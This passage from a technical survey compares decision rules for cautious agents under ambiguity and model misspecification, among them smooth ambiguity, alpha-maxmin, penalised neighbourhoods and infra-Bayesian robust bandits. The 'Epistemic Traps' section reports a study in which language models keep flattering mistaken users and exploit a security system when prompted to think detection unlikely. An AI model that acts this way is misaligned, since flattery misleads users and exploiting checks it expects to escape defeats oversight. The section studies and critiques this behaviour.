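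If people learn that the second urn contains some b balls and some g balls, betting on blue should become more attractive. On Epstein's account, the three labels were equally likely before the news and still are, so only a change in φ could explain the difference, but φ is supposed to be a fixed attitude.

In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) reply that Epstein chose the wrong models, and that each model should describe a possible composition of the second urn. If that urn holds six balls, two of them labelled r, there are five possible compositions, and the chance of drawing blue from the first urn runs from 1/9 to 5/9. The news rules out the two extreme compositions, which narrows the range to 2/9–4/9. With φ unchanged, the bet on blue becomes more attractive, and the agent shows Ellsberg's pattern for both urns.

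Epstein had anticipated this defence and objected that no behaviour could refute the assumption about bets on models if theorists can always enlarge the description. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that their description follows a rule, which is to include all the relevant information people have. They add that researchers can test the assumption when both urns physically exist.

Their reply preserves the separation, but it makes the choice of models matter more. Suppose a designer merges A and E into one model with a weight of 0.501 and a harm probability of about 0.0018. In case 1, the action is worth 8.2 under the merged model, so acting is better than not acting under every model, and the agent acts at every λ. Merging makes sense if E describes a manufacturing fault known to affect about one device in 500, but if E is a rival theory, merging hides the ambiguity that λ is meant to penalise.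 A value of λ chosen for one way of dividing up the models may therefore be wrong for another.

In the second experiment, administrators on opposite sides of the planet each fill an urn with red and blue balls. A person can bet the whole stake on red from one urn or bet half the stake on red from each. Epstein thinks an ambiguity-averse person could reasonably be indifferent between these options, because the urns are unrelated and neither bet offsets the other. Under the smooth rule with a curved φ, the person prefers to split the stake.

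Suppose the chance of red in each urn is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A full bet on one urn is worth 0.2 or 0.8, while a split bet has an even chance of being worth 0.5. Klibanoff and colleagues think splitting the stake is as sensible as diversifying investments, and they cite an experiment in which ambiguity-averse people preferred to split. An agent using alpha-maxmin sees no benefit in splitting, because the best and worst values are still 0.8 and 0.2.

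Hill reports a different criticism, that the smooth model uses an attitude where it should use the strength of the evidence. The agent treats a weight of 0.001 on E the same way whether it comes from thousands of inspections or from a guess. A designer could raise λ when the evidence is poor, but λ would then no longer describe a fixed attitude.

### Telling pessimism from a large model set

Alpha-maxmin has a similar problem with separating attitudes from beliefs. Frick and colleagues prove that, if the model set has more than one model and alpha is not exactly one half, an observer can infer from an agent's choices only whether alpha is above or below one half. Many combinations of alpha and a model set lead to identical choices, so we can't safely treat alpha as a measure of pessimism and the set as a measure of uncertainty.

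In their example, the world is in state 1, 2 or 3, and states 2 and 3 are always equally likely. One agent has a = 3/4 and thinks the probability of state 1 is between 1/6 and 5/6. Another has a = 1 and a range from 1/3 to 2/3. Both value a bet that pays 1 in state 1 at 1/3, and they agree about every other choice. Then they learn that the state is not 3, and update each model by Bayes' rule. The first agent now values the bet at 0.44 and the second values it at 0.5. Someone who saw only the agents' earlier choices could not have predicted this difference.

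A cautious agent may have a high alpha, a large model set or both. This makes it hard for a designer to copy a person's caution, or to check an agent, by watching behavior alone. A designer who sets alpha and the models directly does not have to infer them.

Economists have tried several ways to determine the two parts. Ghirardato and colleagues derived the model set from the agent's choices by finding the preferences that don't depend on ambiguity. Jürgen Eichberger and colleagues showed in 2011 that if the number of states is finite, this approach allows only a = 0 or a = 1, so it excludes the intermediate attitudes the rule was meant to describe.

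Frick and colleagues use the unanimity ranking as extra evidence. If an observer knows both which choices the agent finds uncontroversial and which it makes when forced, only one value of a and one model set fit. The observer might identify the uncontroversial choices by offering the agent, for a small fee, the right to change a decision later, since an agent that is sure of its choice has no reason to pay.

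The main axiom compares each of two options with guaranteed payoffs. One option is more secure than the other if it is uncontroversially better than more of these payoffs, and has more potential if fewer of them are uncontroversially better than it. An agent must prefer an option that has both more security and more potential. This replaces the Caution axiom, which leads to maxmin.

*Foundations of ambiguity models under symmetry* (Klibanoff, Mukerji and colleagues, 2022) considers a situation that repeats forever. Each model then corresponds to a long-run frequency, and bets on these frequencies reveal which models matter to the agent. The method works for both alpha-maxmin and smooth preferences. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives axioms for smooth preferences that need only ordinary choices, not bets on models. It also studies a special case in which the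 agent believes that data could eventually reveal the true model.

For an untried action, the relevant bet is on how often it would cause harm over many trials. An agent's choices between such bets could show whether E matters to it before anyone takes the action, provided the agent believes someone will eventually settle the bets.

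## When the true model is outside the set

Nearly all the guarantees for the rules so far require the true model to be in the agent's set. If it isn't, the set is misspecified. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes misspecification from two milder problems, risk and ambiguity. An agent faces risk when it trusts one model but can't predict chance outcomes. It faces ambiguity when it doesn't know which model in its set is right, and misspecification when the set may not contain the right model.

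The true model enters each guarantee at a different point:

| Rule | Where the guarantee uses the true model | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The true model is one of those that approve the action | The loss has no limit |
| α-rule and β-rule | The bound on failure divides by the prior weight of the true model or its copy | That weight is 0, so the bound is useless |
| Conformal sets | The true model's score has to pass the threshold | Unsafe acts can exceed η, as in SafeCommit's omission experiment |
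| Gathering evidence | Accurate answers never refute the true model | The surviving models can agree on a wrong answer |
| ε-contamination | The true model is one of the mixtures, or kinder to the action | The guarantee covers an unlisted model only if it lies that close to the reference |
| Smooth preferences | The limit on the loss depends on the true model's weight | The limit is infinite |

### Four models that leave out the ice

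Suppose the untried action in case 1 of the worked example is opening a reservoir's old sluice gate, and the agent has dropped model E. Models A to D differ on the strength of the gate, but none of them has a variable for ice. In fact, opening the gate while ice presses against it causes harm with probability 0.2. On an icy day, the action is worth 10 − 1,010 × 0.2 = −192. Under all four models, its value is between 9.5 and 10, so an agent that requires unanimity opens the gate.

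A stricter voting rule would not help, because support is already 100 percent. Adding more models of the same kind would not help either, just as adding language models to a panel does little if they all make the same mistakes.

If the agent had kept model E in its set, E would have blocked the action. But if E is a contrived model with a clause about Tuesdays, its veto would have been right only by luck.

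### Weight gathers on the nearest models

More data may not reveal that the true model is missing from the set. Bayes' rule tends to move the weight to the models in the set that are closest to the truth in relative entropy, a result that goes back to the statistician Robert Berk in 1966.

Suppose the agent also opens some small gates every day. They jam on 20 percent of icy days and never on other days. One day in ten is icy, so the gates jam on 2 percent of days overall. One model puts the jam rate at 1 percent whatever the weather, and another puts it at 3 percent. Their relative entropies are 0.0039 and 0.0019, so the second model is closer. If the two start with equal weight, the second outweighs the first by about 19,000 to 1 after 5,000 days with 100 jams. But its 3 percent rate is wrong every day, too high without ice and far too low with it.

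Closeness also depends on what the agent does. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) averages the relative entropy over the agent's actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. An action it never takes has no weight, so if the agent never operates the old gate, a model could be perfect about the small gates, disastrously wrong about the old one, and still have a distance of 0 from the truth.

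The weights may also never settle. In *Dynamic Decision-making Under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) study an agent that repeatedly chooses between two options using Thompson sampling. Each time, the agent draws a model at random from the posterior and acts on it. If the true model is outside the set, the agent's beliefs can settle on a wrong model or keep shifting between models.

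Such shifts are a problem for an agent with a cut-off, because a model that is right about one danger can lose its veto while that danger is absent. Suppose a model that includes ice gives each ice-free day's results 5 percent less probability than its rival does. If the two models start with equal probability, the ice model's share falls to 0.6 percent after 100 ice-free days. An agent with α = 0.01 then drops it, perhaps just before winter. The martingale argument shows that such a fall is unlikely for the true model, but it doesn't apply to a model that is right only about ice.

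### An agent smaller than its world

A designer could keep adding variables, but there is an argument that the list can never be complete:

1. The agent's computer is part of the world that the agent is trying to predict.
2. A complete model of that world has to cover the computer, including the model running on it, and everything else besides.
3. The computer can't run a model that needs more computation than the computer can perform.

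A short description doesn't avoid the problem. The laws of physics might fit on a page, but working out what they imply for every part of a dam would take far more computation than the agent has. The argument holds only if no shortcut gives exactly the right probabilities, which is plausible for a complicated world but not for a simple game.

Michael Cohen gave two replies in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The first was that his imitator models a person instead of the world, and nothing prevents the imitator from being larger than the person. The second was that for agents that do model the world, the true model only has to cover the world outside the computer, as long as the computer's walls don't break. Such a model is then as true as a model of the whole world.

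Both replies remove the circularity in step 2, since the model no longer has to contain itself. The reply about imitation also makes the task smaller, because a person is much smaller than a world. But a person's choices depend on their surroundings. If the demonstrator leaves the gate shut whenever there is ice, and the imitator has no thermometer, an exact model of the demonstrator's choices must also give the right probability of ice.

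Even if the imitator is large enough to contain the true model, that model may have too little prior weight to be useful. Paul Christiano suspected that solving this problem would also mean giving up realizability. Vanessa Kosoy favoured hypotheses that describe only the parts of reality that an agent has the computing resources to model.

The reply about walls doesn't make the outside world any smaller, so step 3 still applies. The reply also depends on the walls holding. If opening the gate floods the computer, or leads an engineer to rewrite the computer's memory, the model gives no probabilities for what follows. An agent whose actions could have such effects can't rely on this reply.

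### A penalised neighbourhood around each model

An agent can also accept that its list is incomplete and distrust every model on it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, quote the statistician George Box, who granted that all models are wrong but thought it "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". They call the models on the list structured because each was included for substantive reasons. All other probability distributions are unstructured, and the agent uses them only to test how badly the structured models might mislead it.

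Write V_p(f) for the expected value of action f under distribution p, and R(p, m) for the relative entropy of p with respect to model m. In the most tractable version, the agent values the action at

V(f) = the minimum, over all distributions p, of [V_p(f) + ξ × the lowest R(p, m) for any model m in the set].

The penalty works as it does around a single reference model, except that the agent measures the distance from the nearest model in the set. A smaller ξ means more fear of misspecification. The agent doesn't have to search through all the unstructured distributions, because V(f) is also the lowest value, over the models in the set, of

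−ξ ln(the model's expected value of exp(−payoff/ξ)).

In the worked example without E, model D gives the lowest value. The agent acts in case 1 only if ξ is above about 223, and in case 2 only if ξ is above about 27,300.

The formula limits the loss even if the true model is outside the set. Because V(f) is a minimum over all distributions, the action's true expected value plus the penalty on the true distribution can't be less than V(f). The agent acts only if V(f) is above 0, so its expected loss is always less than

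ξ × the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the nearest model.

In the ice example, this relative entropy is about 1.02. With ξ = 250, the agent opens the gate and has an expected loss of 192, within the limit of 255. With ξ = 200, it refuses. But the designer can't calculate the limit in advance, because it depends on how wrong the models are about an action that nobody has tried.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the rule from axioms that include the Consistency and Caution conditions of Gilboa and colleagues. They also prove that if an agent's preferences fit their general formula and it always follows its models' unanimous ranking of actions, it must be using plain maxmin, with no allowance for unstructured distributions. They call such an agent neutral towards misspecification. An agent that fears misspecification must sometimes depart from the unanimous ranking. With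 relative entropy, though, it is still at least as willing to bet on one event as on another if the first is at least as likely under every model.

The penalty term can only lower an action's value compared with maxmin, so the rule keeps every existing veto, including those from contrived models. In case 1, E still blocks the action at every ξ. Like a relative-entropy ball, the rule also gives no weight to a harm if every model assigns it probability 0.

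Formenti describes a later version that drops the Caution axiom. The agent still calculates a penalised value for each model, but it can combine these values in ways other than taking the lowest, so a single model need not have a veto.

Fear of misspecification doesn't always favour the default. Hansen and Sargent criticise the belief that admitting uncertainty should make policy makers more passive. If ice can also damage a closed gate, the default of leaving it shut is no longer certain to be worth 0, so the agent has to apply the same penalty to it.

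### A concern that fades when the models fit

A fixed ξ makes the agent equally suspicious after one day of data and after 10,000. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets this suspicion depend on how well the models have explained past data. The agent calculates an action's penalised value under each model, then averages these values using the posterior weights. With all five models in the worked example, it accepts the action in case 1 if ξ is above about 152. It refuses in case 2 at every ξ, because it would refuse even under ordinary averaging.

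After each observation, the agent compares how well its own models and unstructured alternatives fit the record. A good fit by its own models raises ξ and a poor fit lowers it. If all its models are wrong, the long-run outcome depends on how harshly the agent judges their failures. A lenient agent attributes too much of the poor fit to chance and comes to trust the nearest models completely. A demanding agent overreacts to failures and ends up using maxmin over every distribution that assigns zero probability to outcomes that have zero probability under the true one. An agent that judges its models as a statistician would, with a likelihood-ratio test, falls between the two. If its behaviour settles, it relies on the nearest models but keeps some concern about them.

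Lanzani proves that only this statistical standard gives the agent two properties. Its long-run average payoff is at least what it could have guaranteed itself in the worst case, even if all its models are wrong. If one of its models is right, it has no long-run regret. Neither ordinary averaging nor a fixed ξ achieves both. The theory assumes that every model gives each outcome at least some fixed fraction of its true probability, which excludes a model like A if harm is possible.

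The agent may also cycle between policies. In Lanzani's example, a central bank follows a conservative policy, and its models explain the results well. The bank becomes less concerned that its models are wrong, so it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain those results badly, so the concern returns and the bank goes back to the conservative policy.

A central bank can usually reverse a mistake, but an agent that opens the gate may not be able to. Suppose ξ starts at 100, so the agent refuses in case 1. A long run of well-predicted, ice-free days then raises ξ to 1,000. The agent now values the action at 8.9 and opens the gate on the first icy day, although none of the data concerned the old gate or ice. The guarantee about average payoffs still holds, because a single loss hardly affects an average over an unlimited future.

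### Epistemic Traps

Xu and colleagues argue that misspecification can explain why AI systems persist in flattery and deception. In their model, an AI system can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The system assumes that if users approve of agreement with probability θ, they approve of corrections with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent users who like both.

Suppose users approve of 60 percent of agreements and 90 percent of corrections. A system that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6 and infers that corrections would succeed only 40 percent of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing and never observes that users approve of corrections more often. Xu and colleagues prove that such a system is certain to end up honest only if corrections succeed more than half the time and agreements less than half. If both succeed less than half the time, the system switches back and forth,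 because trying either action makes the other look better.

The researchers tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model answered questions from users with false beliefs by either agreeing or correcting them, and each choice had a set probability of being rewarded. The researchers tried 100 combinations of probabilities, running each for 50 steps and showing the model its last ten results. When only one choice was likely to be rewarded, the models almost always made it. When both were, the outcome varied widely between runs, and when neither was, the models switched most often. These results fit the theory, but they also fit a simpler habit of repeating an action that has just been rewarded and switching after a failure.

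Another experiment let the models exploit a security system or report honestly. An exploit earned 100 if it succeeded and lost 100 if the system caught it, while reporting earned 10. Exploiting was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 45 percent. The researchers used prompts to give the models different beliefs:

| Belief set by the prompt | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| The chance of being caught is below 10 percent | Exploited nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain |
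| Estimate the chance from results, but keep it between 10 and 60 percent | Exploited less as detection became likelier, but often didn't stop |
| The chance of being caught is above 90 percent | Almost never exploited, even when there was no risk |

This result was largely due to the prompts, which instructed the overconfident models to "rarely update" their estimate, even after failures. The experiment shows that models will act on a false belief when a prompt tells them to keep it, but not that they form such beliefs by themselves.

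Xu and colleagues recommend designing agents that can't hold the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. In effect, this builds a permanent assumption against an action the designer chooses into every model in the set. The agent would keep that assumption even if it were false, as with the pessimistic models that passed up risk-free gains. The designer also has to know beforehand which actions to rule out.

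### Predictive checks and catch-all hypotheses

An agent can detect some omissions from its models with a predictive check, which compares familiar data with the patterns the models predict. Suppose ice comes in spells, so that after an icy day the next day is icy 80 percent of the time. About 16 of every 100 small-gate jams are then followed by another jam the next day, whereas the model with a constant 3 percent rate predicts 3. The agent can infer from the mismatch that its models omit something, but not what. It could then stop relying on their agreement and ask a person.

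The check works only if the missing variable changed during the record. If there was never any ice, the constant-rate models could pass every test and still be wrong about the first icy day. The agent must also decide how large a mismatch counts as a failure, and Lanzani's lenient and demanding agents illustrate the two ways to get this wrong.

A designer can also reserve some weight for a catch-all hypothesis ("none of the above"). Bayes' rule can't update this weight until the designer decides what probability the catch-all assigns to the data. If it assigns a 50 percent chance to a jam each day, its weight relative to the 3 percent model falls by nearly half on each day without a jam. The weight soon becomes negligible, although the agent has learned nothing about missing variables.

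A more flexible catch-all starts by treating every jam rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, then learns from the data. Suppose it begins with 1 percent of the weight, and the models with rates of 1 and 3 percent share the rest equally. After the same 5,000 days with 100 jams, the catch-all's weight rises to about 62 percent, a useful warning that the true rate may be neither 1 nor 3 percent.

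Neither version predicts what will happen when the agent opens the old gate. The designer could have the catch-all predict harm from every untried action, but under the unanimity rule it would then veto all of them. The catch-all is more useful as a reason to ask for help than as another model with a veto.

If the catch-all instead counts only in proportion to its weight, it acts like the unknown alternative in ε-contamination, and the designer has to choose that weight. The retraction rates that Ord and colleagues cite are one rough guide. If the catch-all predicts harm with certainty, a weight equal to any of those rates would block the action in case 2, but only the highest would block it in case 1.

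## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and what can be learned with them

A hypothesis about part of the world can be true even if nobody can describe the whole. Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy built a theory of learning on this idea in 2020, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of models that share certain features and leave everything else open. The agent's list of hypotheses doesn't have to include the true model itself, as long as one of the sets on the list contains it.

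Each set must be convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. As under the unanimity rule, adding these mixtures doesn't change the agent's decisions.

### Predicting half of a sequence

Appel and Kosoy give the example of a sequence in which every other bit is 0. Suppose these are the even-numbered bits, and the odd-numbered bits come from a source too complicated to model. Before each bit, the agent can guess its value or pass. A right guess wins 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and passing is worth 0.

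The hypothesis "even bits are 0" contains every model that assigns probability 1 to a 0 at each even position, whatever it predicts for the odd ones. Guessing 0 on an even bit gains 1 under all these models. On an odd bit, any guess loses under at least one of them, so the agent passes. The agent gains 1 for every two bits, whatever the odd bits are.

An ordinary Bayesian agent needs models that give a probability for every bit. Suppose the even bits of a sequence are always 0, and the agent has two models, "all bits are 0" and "every bit is a fair coin toss". The first odd bit that comes up 1 refutes the all-zeros model, even though it was right about the even bits. The agent is left with the coin model, so it never learns to predict the even bits.

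A third model, in which the even bits are zeros and the odd bits are coin tosses, would solve that problem but could create another. If a right guess won 1.2, the agent would expect to gain 0.1 from each guess at an odd bit. Someone who could predict its guesses and choose the odd bits could then make it lose every time.

The same approach can help with the reservoir gate. In models A to D, the probability of harm is at most 0.0005 in all weather, but the true probability on icy days was 0.2. A hypothesis that kept the 0.0005 limit for ice-free days and set no limit for icy days would contain the true model. In case 1, an agent with only this hypothesis would open the gate on ice-free days and leave it shut on icy ones. But the designer would still have to suspect that ice matters. If the hypothesis applied the limit to every day, it would exclude the true model, and the agent would make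 the same mistake as before.

Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers a related method in which the agent groups detailed states of the world and leaves open what happens within each group. The agent's performance guarantees still hold in the detailed world.

### Worst case within a hypothesis, average across hypotheses

The agent gives each hypothesis h a weight, w_h. It values an action f at

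V(f) = Σ w_h × (the lowest V_m(f) of any model m in h),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If every hypothesis contains a single model, this is ordinary averaging. If there is only one hypothesis, it is maxmin.

Suppose the agent in the worked example has two hypotheses. The main one contains models A to D and has a weight of 0.999, and the other contains only E and has a weight of 0.001. In case 1 the action is worth 0.999 × 9.495 − 0.001 × 899, or about 8.59. The table compares this with two other ways of grouping the same models:

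| Grouping | Value in case 1 | Value in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each model separate (averaging) | 9.01 | −4.78 |
| A to D together, E separate | 8.59 | −11.0 |
| All five together (maxmin) | −899 | −13,499 |

When E is separate, the agent acts in case 1 and refuses in case 2. An agent that requires unanimity over the union of the two sets refuses in both. E's weight would have to rise above about 1 percent to block the action in case 1. Kosoy's margin rule also lets weight override an objection, but in these two cases the size of the predicted loss matters too.

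Weight has no such effect inside a hypothesis. The main hypothesis takes its value from D, its most pessimistic member, even though A had ten times D's weight in the original example. If the designer moves E into the main hypothesis, E determines the value and the agent refuses in both cases.

A contrived model therefore loses its veto only if it is in a separate hypothesis with little weight. It keeps the veto if a trusted hypothesis doesn't constrain the untried action, because that hypothesis then contains every possible model of the action, including the contrived ones. If the agent has two hypotheses, one containing only a reference model and the other containing every model, the rule is the same as ε-contamination, where ε is the weight of the second hypothesis.

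However the models are grouped into hypotheses, the rule is at least as cautious as averaging over the same models and at most as cautious as unanimity. Its safety guarantee is weaker than under unanimity. Suppose the true model is in a hypothesis with weight w, and the action's worst-case value is at most 10 under every other hypothesis. If the agent acts, its true expected loss is less than 10(1 − w)/w. When w is 0.001, this limit is 9,990, the same as for averaging.

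Some alarming hypotheses have no effect on which action the agent chooses. In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader asked about an agent that is playing a simple game while a meteor might be about to kill it. Suppose the agent gives 95 percent weight to the game continuing as normal and 5 percent to "anything could happen, including the meteor". In the worst case under the meteor hypothesis, the agent dies whatever it does. The hypothesis therefore changes the value of every action by the same amount, and the agent can ignore it.

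The reader objected that some actions, such as saying goodbye, might still be worthwhile if the meteor came. Suppose saying goodbye is worth 1 whether or not the meteor comes, while the game is worth 10 if it doesn't come and 0 if it does. An agent that applies maxmin to the union of the two hypotheses says goodbye. An agent that weights them values the game at 9.5 and keeps playing. Unlike the meteor hypothesis, model E doesn't drop out of the decision, because under E the agent can avoid the harm by refusing to act.

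### Updating and the branch that didn't happen

An agent that relies on worst cases can come to regret its own plans, as the maxmin agent did in the climate example. The 2020 post illustrates the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". Its only hypothesis contains two models and their mixtures:

- Under COPY, the agent earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
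- Under REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

If the agent doesn't randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" every time, which is worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 under COPY but only 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS.

Now the coin lands heads. Both models gave this a probability of one half, so updating each by Bayes' rule doesn't favour either. Each answer earns 1 under one model and 0 under the other, so both have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

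To avoid this, the agent also counts what it expected to earn if the coin had landed tails. If it planned to say "tails" in that event, this off-history value is 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS:

| Answer after heads | Value under COPY | Value under REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

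The agent says "tails", as planned.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the general rule. For each model m, the agent stores a scale c, which starts at 1, and an offset b, which starts at 0. It values an option f at

c × V_m(f) + b.

After each observation, the agent makes three changes:

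1. It adds to b the expected reward from the histories that the observation ruled out, multiplied by c.
2. It multiplies c by the probability that the model gave to the observation.
3. It rescales the whole set, so that a certain payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a certain payoff of 1 is worth 1.

If the agent has only one model, the offset is the same for every option, so it can't affect the agent's choice. When every hypothesis contains a single model, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

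The offset also removes the regret in the climate example. Both bets would have paid if sensitivity had been high, so each model's offset is the probability it assigns to high sensitivity. With the offset, the bet on "medium or high" is still worth 2/3 under every model after the news, and the bet on "low or high" is still worth little more than 1/3 in the worst case. Infra-Bayesian updating adds no models, unlike the remedy of Bastianello and colleagues, but it requires the agent to remember what it would have done in situations that never arose.

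Aryal and colleagues used this rule in what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with a finite number of outcomes and no lasting state. The update creates no new extreme points in the set, so the agent needs to store only those points. In a partly unpredictable environment, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents.

### Regret against a guarantee

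Researchers usually study what such agents can learn with a repeated game, which Kosoy introduced as "imprecise bandits" and later work calls "robust bandits". An adversary first picks the true hypothesis from a list that the agent knows. In each round, the agent chooses an action, or "arm". The adversary then chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from it. The adversary can choose a different distribution each round, based on everything that has happened so far.

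Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee itself if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The agent's regret over T rounds is

T × V* − its expected total reward.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some agent can keep its regret over T rounds below a constant times T^p, with p less than 1, whichever hypothesis is true. Its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero as T grows.

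In the bit-guessing game, suppose the agent has four hypotheses: even bits are 0, even bits are 1, odd bits are 0, and odd bits are 1. Each guarantees a gain of 1 for every two bits. The agent can bet on one hypothesis until a guess fails, then switch to another. Each failure lowers its total by 2, because the agent loses 1 instead of gaining 1, and there can be at most three failures. Its regret is therefore at most 6, however long the sequence is, and it never has to model the unpredictable bits.

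Kosoy accepts that this is a weaker standard than usual, because it compares the agent's performance with a guarantee rather than with the best it could have done in hindsight. If the odd bits were all 1, an agent that ignored them would still have no regret under these hypotheses, as long as it won its bets on the even bits.

### Which classes an agent can learn

In an example from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), an agent sets how long each traffic light stays red or green each day, and tries to reduce waiting times. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average number of trips is steady, but the split depends on the weather, the films on show and the lights themselves. The agent's hypotheses specify the average total but not the split.

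Kosoy proves that the regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the average shortfall falls tenfold when the number of rounds rises a hundredfold. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm.
- The restrictions are linear equations, such as "trips to the beach and trips to the cinema add up to this total".
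- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and can't change too abruptly.
- A fixed number of parameters describes the whole class of hypotheses in a linear way.

The constant grows with the number of parameters. It also grows if the restrictions meet the range of possible outcomes only near its edge, because a small error in estimating them can then greatly change the worst case. The regret grows only as the logarithm of N if there is a clear gap between the hypotheses. Such a gap exists if, whenever a rival hypothesis would lead the agent to a worse arm by offering at least as good a guarantee, it makes noticeably different predictions about that arm.

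Kosoy's learner is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic across them. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, it picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results allow it to narrow the set of hypotheses substantially. This learner would try the action in the worked example, because the hypothesis containing A to D guarantees more reward than the default. If E were true, the learner would find out by causing harm. The regret bound permits this because rewards are bounded and each round starts afresh, so one early loss hardly affects the long-run average.

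*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory beyond linear classes. It measures how much regret an agent could suffer from hypotheses that are almost indistinguishable from its current beliefs, meaning within an error of ε (here not the contamination share). If the regret shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can estimate outcomes well enough, the class is learnable. If the regret shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no agent can learn the class.

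The estimation method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a trader who bets against the market's forecast whenever the two disagree. The total money is fixed, so no trader can keep making a profit, and the forecast can't stay far from what the true hypothesis allows. An extra, pessimistic trader bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. It is needed because a forecast can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too high. If an arm's reward is at least 0.7 under the true hypothesis and is in fact 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but could mislead the agent.

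For linear classes, Appel and Kosoy keep the √T rate and reduce the dependence on the number of parameters from its square to its first power. They also consider tasks with several steps, in which the adversary partly controls what happens next. With H steps per episode, n states and k actions, their regret over T episodes is roughly

H√(n³kT),

compared with an earlier bound that grew as T^(2/3). They assume that the expected total reward in an episode is at most 1 for at least one way the adversary could behave. Their algorithm is too slow to run on large problems.

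Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for the special case where the arms and outcomes are points inside balls, the reward is linear, and the hypotheses are linear equations that stay clear of the edge. Its regret is again about √T, and they show that no algorithm can improve on this except by logarithmic factors. Their first version had regret of about T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. Ignoring constants, that lowers the regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

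The fast learner plays one arm at a time and keeps a running average of the outcomes. It also maintains an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about the true hypothesis. When the average falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses a new arm. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the ellipsoid's size, so the number of switches grows only with the logarithm of T.

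### Classes that are too large

A class can be so rich that no agent can learn it. Suppose the agent in the bit-guessing game has a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence. An agent that knew which hypothesis was true would earn 1 per bit. But if the sequence is generated by fair coin flips, an agent without that knowledge earns 0 per bit on average, so its expected regret grows by 1 with every bit.

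Inequalities can also make a class too hard to learn. Kosoy studied hypotheses that place the average outcome on one side of a boundary instead of exactly on it. In D dimensions, the regret over N rounds can grow at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). With D = 21 that is N^0.9, so cutting the average regret per round tenfold could take ten billion times as many rounds. Kosoy also found that regret bounds are often poor when each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward and the agent sees only its reward.

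These results matter for safety because a limit on the probability of harm is an inequality. The difficulty arises when there are infinitely many arms. With a short list of arms, the agent can use standard methods for adversarial games, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the product of the number of arms and the number of rounds.

Other classes are learnable in principle, but learning them takes too much computation. Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to their special case make it NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. One such change is to use probability distributions over a list of possibilities as outcomes, instead of points in a ball. Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best arm is easy if the agent knows the true hypothesis,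 but learning is still hard.

### Missing models and irreversible mistakes

When Appel and Kosoy published their first posts, Michael Cohen commented that he and Hutter had very similar ideas in their paper on pessimism. Kosoy read some of the paper and disagreed. Cohen's pessimism is a way to avoid traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo, but it assumes realizability. Infra-Bayesianism deals with missing models, which Kosoy considered a largely separate problem from traps.

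Cohen agreed that his proofs assume realizability and that some of them concern traps. But he pointed out that the two kinds of agent choose actions similarly, and concluded that he and Kosoy were proving very different things about similar objects. Kosoy replied that both approaches use maxmin, so it might be possible to merge them.

| | Cohen and Hutter's agent | Infra-Bayesian learner |
|---|---|---|
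| Takes the worst case over | The models with the most posterior weight | The models within each hypothesis |
| Where the true model must be | Among the models the agent can consider | Inside one of the hypotheses |
| Guarantee | It probably never causes an unprecedented event, except through its mentor | Its average reward approaches the best guarantee under the true hypothesis |
| Main gap | The true model may be missing | It may have to make mistakes in order to learn |

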